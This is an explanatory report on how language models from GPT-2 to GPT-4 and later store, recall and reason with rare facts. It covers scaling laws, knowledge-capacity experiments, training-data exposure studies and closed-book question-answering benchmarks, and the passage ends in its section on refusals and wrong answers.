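# How language models' recall of scattered facts and multi-step reasoning changed from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and after

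## The question, the models and five abilities to keep apart

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build it by running it over an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web, and adjusting it until its predictions improve. In the process, the model also learns facts. The capital of France appears many thousands of times in that writing, but most facts appear far less often. The year a small bridge opened might appear in two or three places, in different wordings, among millions of documents.

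Are newer and larger models better at retrieving details like that one, and at reasoning with them? If so, did the gain come from scale (bigger models, more text, more computing), architecture (the design of the network) or the training method? The cause matters for predicting what the next model will do, because building a bigger version of the same model only helps if size caused the earlier gains.

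### The exchange of April 2023

A casual version of the question comes from the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), part of the blog's regular column on forecasting, asked how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would do on a prediction market. The post had little evidence. It described a 2022 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which a variant of the much older GPT-2, given news articles, answered forecasting questions better than chance but much worse than people.

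In the comments, one participant linked an article in which Damien Laird argued that language models were well behind human forecasters but could catch up quickly. A reader of that article replied that they had been inventing puzzles for GPT-4, and that on offbeat questions it left out relevant points it almost certainly had the information for, such as the stretch in a rope made of denim. The reader felt sure that GPT-4 would have got each missing point right if asked about it directly, but did not describe trying this. The reader added that forecasting depends on finding such points unprompted, because a forecaster has to consider many possible clues, none of them labelled as useful.

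The answer to this comment granted the weakness and offered four ways in which it might shrink:

1. Better prompting. A request for a more detailed explanation would probably have drawn out some of what GPT-4 skipped, though the writer doubted that prompting alone would bring models level with human forecasters.
2. Scale and architecture. GPT-4 seemed "much, much better at pulling in relevant scattered details from its training" than GPT-2. How much of the remaining problem would go away with further improvement was "not at all clear" to the writer.
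3. Longer context. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and it was growing fast. With a large enough window, a user could paste in whole books on rope-making.
4. Outside tools. A program built around the model could search the web, summarize what it found, and turn the results into a forecast as a series of updates to a starting estimate.

Longer context and outside tools avoid the problem of recall by supplying the facts. Prompting is meant to get more out of a model without changing it. Only the point about scale and architecture concerns what the model itself has retained and can use, and that point rests on the writer's untested impression of two models released four years apart. The impression is plausible, but it doesn't establish which ability improved or what improved it.

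### How developers build these models

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and its size is the number of parameters. A model has no copy of its training text to look things up in, so anything it retains from that text is in its parameters.

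Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token. As Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wrote it for GPT-2, the probability of a text x made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ is a product of predictions, each of which depends on everything before it:

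p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose the training text contains the words "the bridge opened in 1962". When the model reaches "in", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

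Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model answers, refuses and reasons. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but can still greatly change what a user sees, because a model may have encoded a fact in pretraining and then decline to give it, or give it only when the question is asked in a certain way.

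Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

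Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know how loss changes as N, D and C grow. They trained many models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For size the relation was

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

where N꜀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so the returns are steady but modest: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. GPT-3 has roughly 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and by this formula that alone, given enough text, would multiply the loss by about 0.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models whose slope can differ from one training regime to another. Nobody has derived them as universal theorems.

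The first version of the law also led developers astray on one point. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on size: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different answer, partly because they adjusted the learning-rate schedule (how fast training changes the parameters) to the length of each run, where the earlier work had kept it fixed. They fitted the loss as

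L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

in which E is the unpredictability of language itself, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little text. Minimizing this for a fixed budget means growing size and text in about equal proportion. To check the prediction they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests, and better than GPT-3 as well. The rule of thumb that came out of this work, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. Parameter counts on their own are therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

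Another reason to be careful when applying scaling laws to scattered facts is that loss is an average over every token in the text. The few tokens that give a small bridge's opening year barely affect it. A falling loss therefore shows that a model predicts text better overall, but not which facts it has learned.

Mixture-of-experts models have made model size harder to interpret. They use only part of their parameters for each token, so their total and active sizes differ, sometimes by a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues mention early examples with 1.2 and 1.7 trillion parameters that needed relatively little computation for their size. When someone quotes a parameter count for such a model, it matters whether they mean the total or the active size.

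A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When the examples in the prompt included their working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. At the time, the technique improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

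### Three generations of GPT

OpenAI's publications are the best source on what changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4, though the later ones are less informative. A paper by Radford and colleagues and an announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describe GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), describes GPT-3 at length and breaks down its training text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many test scores but almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model.

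| Model | Date | Size | Training text | Post-training | What OpenAI did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion parameters | WebText: 40 GB, about 8 million web documents, no links after December 2017, no Wikipedia | None | At first, the dataset, the training code and the full model's parameter values |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens: filtered web crawl (60%), an enlarged WebText (22%), two book collections (8% each), Wikipedia (3%) | None in the version that the paper tests | Which books the two collections contain |
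| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not disclosed | Public and licensed data, the vast majority from before the end of September 2021 | RLHF | Size and other details of architecture, hardware, training compute, how it assembled the data, details of the training method |

Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, changing only the pattern in which some layers connect tokens to one another. They made the model about a hundred times larger and trained it on far more text. The filtered web crawl alone was 570 GB, about fourteen times the size of GPT-2's entire dataset.

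OpenAI withheld most of the details of the step to GPT-4, citing competition and safety. According to *Mantic Monday 4/24/23*, a betting market on the subject ran into difficulty because the company had not said how many parameters GPT-4 had. OpenAI's published comparisons are also mostly with GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, so comparing GPT-4 with GPT-2 requires piecing together evidence from different tests.

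### One bridge, five abilities

"Pulling in scattered details" can mean at least five things, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose the Tarn Lane bridge, a road bridge in a small town, opened in 1962, and the training text gives the year only twice, once in a county register and once, in different words, in a walking guide. Each appearance of a fact in the training text, in any wording, is one exposure. With two exposures, the opening year is a long-tail fact, one the model has had very few chances to learn.

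The first ability is storage. A model has stored the year if its parameters encode it, whether or not the model can produce it. A model might complete a sentence that copies the wording of the county register but fail when a user asks for the same fact in an ordinary question. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

Direct recall is the ability to give a stored fact when asked for it. If someone asks "When did the Tarn Lane bridge open?", the model has to answer 1962 without a search engine or documents to consult. Brown and colleagues call such questions "closed-book". Most tests of factual knowledge measure direct recall, which is one reason the evidence on it is better than the evidence on the other four abilities.

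A second fact comes from a different document, a list of mayors showing that Ellen Marsh served from 1961 to 1963. Answering "Who was mayor in the year the Tarn Lane bridge opened?" requires combining the two facts. A hop is one step from a known item to a fact about it. This is a two-hop question because the model must go from the bridge to 1962 and from 1962 to Marsh. It can write down the year first, as a chain of thought, or answer "Ellen Marsh" with no visible step in between, which is called latent multi-hop reasoning. Success at one may not carry over to the other, because in latent reasoning the model has no written year to work from. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model combined the facts. If an old newspaper described Marsh cutting the ribbon, the model could link her to the bridge directly, without using the year.

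The question would test out-of-context reasoning if the training text did not include the register and the walking guide. The only remaining evidence of the opening year would be a 2012 newspaper report on the bridge's fiftieth anniversary and a 1987 parish newsletter on its twenty-fifth, neither of which contains the year 1962. If either document were in the prompt, the model could find the year by subtraction. But both appeared only in training, probably far apart among millions of unrelated documents, and before anyone had asked when the bridge opened. If the model can still answer 1962, it has inferred the year from documents that are not in the prompt and do not individually state it.

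The boundary with combining facts is blurry, since no document says who was mayor "in the year the bridge opened" either. As a working distinction, in the mayor question each fact is stated plainly somewhere and the question specifies how to connect them, whereas in the anniversary case the model has to work out the opening year itself from indirect evidence.

Finally, suppose someone asks, "How likely is it that the council will close the Tarn Lane bridge to traffic within five years?" The question does not mention the year the bridge opened, but a bridge from 1962 is now over sixty years old, and age affects wear, repair costs and whether a council would rather close a bridge than fix it. A model shows unprompted recall if it uses the opening year in its estimate without being asked to. A model could answer the direct question correctly every time and still fail to use the year here.

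Separating these five abilities shows how both people in the 2023 exchange could easily have been right. The reader complained about unprompted recall and took direct recall for granted. The reply compared GPT-4 with GPT-2 in terms vague enough to apply to any of the five.

Separating these abilities also helps testers diagnose errors. If a model misses the mayor question, a tester can ask separately for the opening year and for the mayor in 1962. If the model gets both right, it failed to combine the facts. If it gets either wrong, the tester still doesn't know whether it can combine them.

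### Why comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 does not reveal a cause

Suppose that GPT-2 cannot give the Tarn Lane bridge's opening year and GPT-4 can. The reason may be their training text rather than their size. If the year appeared only on Wikipedia, GPT-2 was probably never trained on it, because Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents from its training text. (They did so because other datasets draw on Wikipedia, and overlap with test material would have made their results harder to interpret.) GPT-3's training, by contrast, went over Wikipedia 3.4 times on average. A small model with the right page in its training text could conceivably do better on this question than a large one without it. Similarly, if the bridge opened in 2018, that was too late for GPT-2's training text, whatever the model's size.

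The form of the question also affects how much a model appears to know. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and a bare question is not always a good cue for an answer. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, when the prompt held only an instruction, and 41.5% when it also held worked examples. The parameters were identical, so the model had stored the same facts both times. Post-training like GPT-4's can make a model better at answering bare questions, so some of the apparent improvement in memory between generations may come from this instead.

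Scores on reasoning are no easier to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. This 35-point gap reflects at least three differences between the results. GPT-4 is the newer and presumably more capable model. OpenAI also disclosed that it had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and that the GPT-4 score used a chain of thought while the GPT-3.5 score did not. We can't tell from the two scores how much each difference contributed.

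Showing what caused a change requires holding the other possible causes constant, and some of the evidence comes from experiments designed this way. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. If the largest model recalls a fact that the smallest does not, different training text is an unlikely explanation. However, training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with D fixed it rises in proportion to size. The experiment therefore separates the effect of size from that of the amount of text, but not from that of compute.

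## How many scattered facts a model can store

A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a limited number of facts like the Tarn Lane bridge's opening year. To find that limit, researchers measure knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. Someone who knows only that the bridge opened in the twentieth century has a hundred years to choose from, so learning the year is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A model that has narrowed it down to two equally likely years has stored about 5.6 of those bits.

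### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many facts real text contains or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, then wrote short biographies by filling in sentence templates. There were 300 possible universities, so specifying a person's university takes 8.2 bits. All the attributes except the name total about 47.6 bits per person.

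Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes only on these biographies. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct names and attributes, ignoring the filler words in between. A model has stored no information about a person's university if it gives the right one a probability of 1/300, and all 8.2 bits if it gives it a probability of 1. They added up the stored bits over all the people and divided by the number of parameters to get the model's bits per parameter.

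With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. The facts about ten million invented people amount to roughly 500 million bits, so a model would need about 250 million parameters to store them. The exposures were almost never identical, because each attribute had 50 possible templates and the order of the sentences varied. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the stored facts, so the figure measures usable facts and not only familiar sentences.

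With 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

A model's architecture affected its capacity less than how often it saw each fact in training. At 1,000 exposures per fact, every design that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored close to 2 bits per parameter, but at 100 exposures GPT-2's design stored 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs. Capacity also fell by only a factor of 1.3 in a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts, even though it used just 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

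### Why another method gives 3.6

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits of information, so each string holds 704. No part of a random string helps to predict the rest, so a model can predict the rest only if it has memorised the string.

Morris and colleagues measured memorisation by compression. If a string takes 704 bits to write down, but only 104 with the help of a model's predictions, the model has memorised 600 bits of it. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They call these figures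 lower bounds, since training may not find the best parameter settings.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter seems to come mostly from what each method counts. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its training data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. *Linger and Lose* (2026) scored the same models both ways, also using models trained on invented people. For ordinary 16-bit models, the Morris-style estimate was 1.55 to 2.13 times the other, a range that includes the 1.8-fold gap between 2 and 3.6. The excess was information about particular people beyond the six scored attributes. It is still an open question which method better captures factual knowledge.

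Repetition may also contribute. A model with 7 million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 36,000 random strings. Over the million training steps that Morris and colleagues used, each string in a set of that size would appear more than 50,000 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their data at most 1,000 times.

Neither number holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a Morris-style test with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to estimate undisclosed model sizes from factual recall, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The figure of 2 is the more useful one here because it is based on facts that a model can give when asked.

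### Room to spare

Applied to the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the estimates give these limits:

| Bits per parameter | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts with 100 exposures) | 1.5 billion bits (0.19 GB) | 175 billion bits (22 GB) |
| 2 (facts with 1,000 exposures) | 3 billion bits (0.38 GB) | 350 billion bits (44 GB) |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 5.4 billion bits (0.68 GB) | 630 billion bits (79 GB) |

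At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 could store the attributes of 63 million invented people, not counting their names, and a model the size of GPT-3 could store those of 7.4 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. By that estimate, GPT-3 also had room for many obscure facts, such as the opening years of local bridges. Yet it answered more than half of the questions in WebQuestions incorrectly, even with worked examples in the prompt.

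So lack of room can't be the whole explanation. The limits in the table assume a model that only stores facts, whereas a real model also needs parameters for grammar, style, arithmetic and code. The larger problem is probably the training text, in which most facts get far fewer than 1,000 exposures and are surrounded by a lot of text that isn't worth remembering.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of that surrounding text by mixing junk into the biographies. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each fact, a factor of 3 with 300, and a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might precede a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A model is therefore more likely to store a rare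 fact from a recognisably good source than the same fact from a random page.

Models can also fail to learn real facts when they have plenty of capacity. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained pretrained models further on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. Picking the right answer from the database's 10.5 million entities takes at most about 23 bits per fact, or around 1.1 billion bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could store 26 billion bits, yet it scored only 82% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. This comparison somewhat overstates the spare capacity, because the model already stored what it had learned in pretraining. Every model did worse on facts about rarely mentioned entities, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference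 on those facts.

### Counting exposures in real training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how exposure to a fact during training affects recall in models trained on ordinary text. They worked mainly with two model families whose training data is public, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). For each of thousands of quiz questions, they needed to know how many training documents could have taught a model the answer.

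To count relevant documents, the researchers ran 2.1 terabytes of training data through a program that identifies the people, places and things in a text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something related. Of ten documents counted as relevant, a model may therefore be able to learn the fact from only three or four.

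Even so, accuracy rose with both the number of relevant documents and the size of the model. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

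Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained the model again from scratch. The new model did much worse on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. Results changed little on questions that had only had a few, because the original model had mostly got those wrong too. Both models had the same size and architecture, so this is good evidence that exposure causes recall rather than merely correlating with it.

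Collecting more web text helps little with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues expected little improvement from a dataset five times as large. They also found that facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others, with rank correlations between five collections ranging from 0.87 to 0.97.

They also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the figure in the paper's introduction is one quadrillion, or 10¹⁵.

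This estimate is now of historical interest. It extends a line nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model on it and assumes that developers would change only model size. They soon changed much more, including the amount of training data. The largest models of BLOOM's time had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, but by 2024, as Morris and colleagues note, a model with only 8 billion parameters had trained on 15 trillion. The line does show that making BLOOM bigger, with the same training, was a very slow way to teach it rare facts.

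### How a model acquires a fact

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) bears on why a few exposures achieve so little. The researchers followed small models through training to see when they learned facts. They also used invented biographies, and they tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help.

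Very early in training, the models learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Progress then stalled, and for a long stretch they did no better than the best possible guesses from those statistics alone. They began to learn who was born where only after this stall, which lasted longer when there were more people. The formula that Zucchet and colleagues fitted gives a stall of about 750 training steps for 10,000 people and 4,800 for 100,000.

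The stall seems to be the time the model needs to learn to look facts up. To predict "Shanghai" at the end of "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", a model has to carry information about the name forward to where the city appears. It has to learn to do this with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Until then, an error in predicting the city produces hardly any useful correction in the part of the network that would store facts about Zhu. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of a trained model into a new one, the stall disappeared.

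The effect of common facts on rare ones is therefore more complicated than competition. When some people appeared much more often than others, the models got through the stall sooner, presumably because they could learn the lookup from the frequent names. They then learned the infrequent people more slowly, since those people had fewer exposures. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better. These results come from small models trained on artificial text, and Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that a large model goes through similar stalls on natural text.

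As soon as a model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident but wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about people in its training text. Adding facts later was difficult because the models lost much of what they had stored about the old people within the first few hundred steps of training on new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this loss.

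### Size and exposure in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to predict recall from model size and exposure together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the publication database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service scored how well the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each of the 8,913 resulting references matched real publications, and another language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Each reference's quality, between 0 and 1, is the product of these two scores.

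The smallest models did little more than fill in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, used as a proxy for exposure because the researchers could not see the models' training text. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values were α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

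The idea behind the formula is that a network stores facts as directions in a space and has more facts than independent directions, so the directions overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, it gets that fact's signal plus some interference from all the others. More exposure to a fact strengthens its signal. A larger model has more dimensions, N, which weakens the interference because the typical overlap between two random directions shrinks as 1/√N. Recall succeeds when the signal is stronger than the interference, so it depends on the ratio of the two. Taking the logarithm of that ratio turns multiplication into addition, which is why size and exposure appear in the formula as two terms in a sum. Smith and colleagues caution that their data are consistent with this formula but do not rule out others.

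For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum inside σ is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. For a topic with only 1,000 works, the sum falls by 0.46 and the quality drops to 0.25. To get back to 0.35, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46 / 1.48 = 0.31, which means about doubling the model's size. A model with 143 billion parameters should do as well on the rarer topic as the 70-billion-parameter model does on the more common one.

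S counts the works on a topic, not the model's exposures to any one reference. A topic with ten times as many works also has more works to know about, so each probably gets less than ten times the exposure. If so, making up for a tenfold drop in exposure to each work would take more than a doubling in model size.

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Within single families of models, the reported figures are 74–94%, though each of those fits uses only three to six models. Much of the remaining variance seems to come from training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05.

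Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled, the median had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. But obscure topics remained difficult even for the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The coefficients as printed give about 33 trillion, and both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, like the one from BLOOM.

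The study has other limitations. It covers only scholarly references in English, and it measures direct recall rather than storage. It is also correlational, so it can't show by itself that exposure or size causes better recall, although the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues supports a causal role for exposure. One author co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four ran the comparison with human reviewers, in which the service agreed with people 94.4% of the time and never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

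### Facts and passages

Storing a fact is different from memorising the exact wording of a passage that contains it. Researchers often test for memorised passages because they can automate the test and because the passages may contain private information.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from its training text, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and saw the same training data in the same order. The largest model had memorised 95.6% of the passages that the smallest one had, but those made up only 19.7% of everything the largest model had memorised. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 55.4% of the passages that the largest one had.

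A developer who trains a small model first therefore can't rely on it to show which passages a larger model will retain. The same may be true of facts, but Biderman and colleagues did not test this. The formula from Smith and colleagues has a similar limit, since it predicts the average quality of a model's references on a topic but not which papers the model will recall.

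## Answering direct questions about rare facts, from GPT-2 to today

A stored fact helps the user only if the model can produce it when asked. Researchers measure this direct recall by asking short closed-book questions and counting the correct answers.

A model's score on direct questions counts correct guesses as well as recalled facts. In 2019, Radford and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a trivial program that gave one stock answer to every "who" question, another to every "where" question, and so on. The program got 1.0% of the questions right, and the smallest version of GPT-2 did no better.

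The score also depends on how willing a model is to answer. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so

accuracy = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are correct

Suppose a model can reliably answer 30 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 70 correctly. If it answers everything, it will get about 44 right and 56 wrong. If it answers only the 30 and declines the rest, it will get 30 right and none wrong. The stored facts are the same in both cases, but accuracy over all 100 questions is about 44% or 30% depending on whether the model guesses, which post-training can change.

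### Scores from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The longest-running comparison uses Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of them correctly when given some example questions and answers in the prompt, while systems of the time that searched through documents managed 30 to 50%. GPT-2's accuracy rose to 63.1% on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Its most confident answer was that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but it was also fairly confident, wrongly, that California was the largest US state by land area.

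Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, which takes its questions from quiz websites. Four of their eight model sizes show the pattern:

| Parameters | Natural Questions, no examples | Natural Questions, 64 examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 32.1% |
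| 13 billion | 7.8% | 21.0% | 41.8% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 14.6% | 29.9% | 64.3% | 71.2% |

The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters is slightly smaller than GPT-2, yet with examples in its prompt it scored more than twice as high on Natural Questions, so size can't explain the gap. The training text probably explains a good part of it, because the answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, which was in GPT-3's training text but not in GPT-2's. The prompt may matter too, since the same model scored only 4.4% without examples. Going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters on the same training text tripled the score.

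Other laboratories also found that larger models scored higher, with exceptions that suggest training matters too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that scores on Natural Questions with one example in the prompt rose from 0.1% at 44 million parameters to 20.1% at 280 billion. GPT-3 scored 23.0% with far fewer parameters, and DeepMind's researchers suspected that it did better because it had trained on 50% more examples from Wikipedia. They also noticed that Gopher tended to add extra information to its answers, so the scoring rule marked many correct answers wrong. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reached 36.6% on Natural Questions after extra training for answering questions, compared with GPT-3's 29.9%, but GPT-3 beat it on TriviaQA by 71.2% to 60.5%. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a Meta model with 13 billion parameters was competitive with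 GPT-3 on both tests.

The best comparison for GPT-4 comes from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). In April 2023, the researchers gave OpenAI's models only the questions, with nothing added. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, and the researchers also judged every answer themselves.

| Model | Natural Questions, program | Natural Questions, human | TriviaQA, program | TriviaQA, human |
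|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |

GPT-3's 29.9% and GPT-4's 61.8% on Natural Questions are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, removed questions with changing answers or clearly wrong reference answers, which left 3,020 of the original 3,610. Their scoring program was also more lenient than the exact matching that earlier researchers used, and a long answer has more chances to contain the right words. Switching from the program to human judges adds 17 points to GPT-4's score, more than the 13-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 when people judge both.

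GPT-4 is still clearly ahead of its predecessors under the same conditions. But these questions are a weak test of rare facts, because they come from search engines, where people tend to ask about well-known things. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could search the web, scored 79.9% and 89.6% with the human judges, almost the same as GPT-4 answering from memory.

### Rare facts, wrong answers and refusals

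Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *Head-to-Tail*, a test that covers obscure subjects and counts refusals separately. They generated 18,171 questions, such as where a particular researcher took his doctorate, from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge. They ranked each database's entries by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The least popular group is by far the largest and contains over 99.9% of the films. They prompted the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident.

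| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% | 59% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 26% |
| LLaMA (33 billion parameters) | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 19% |

The older and smaller LLaMA gave more correct answers than Llama 2, but it attempted nearly every question and got four out of five wrong, while Llama 2 declined more than half. These figures therefore don't show that LLaMA had stored more facts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about equally accurate when they answered, so most of the ten-point difference in correct answers comes from GPT-4 answering more often. This suggests that GPT-4 recalled more facts.

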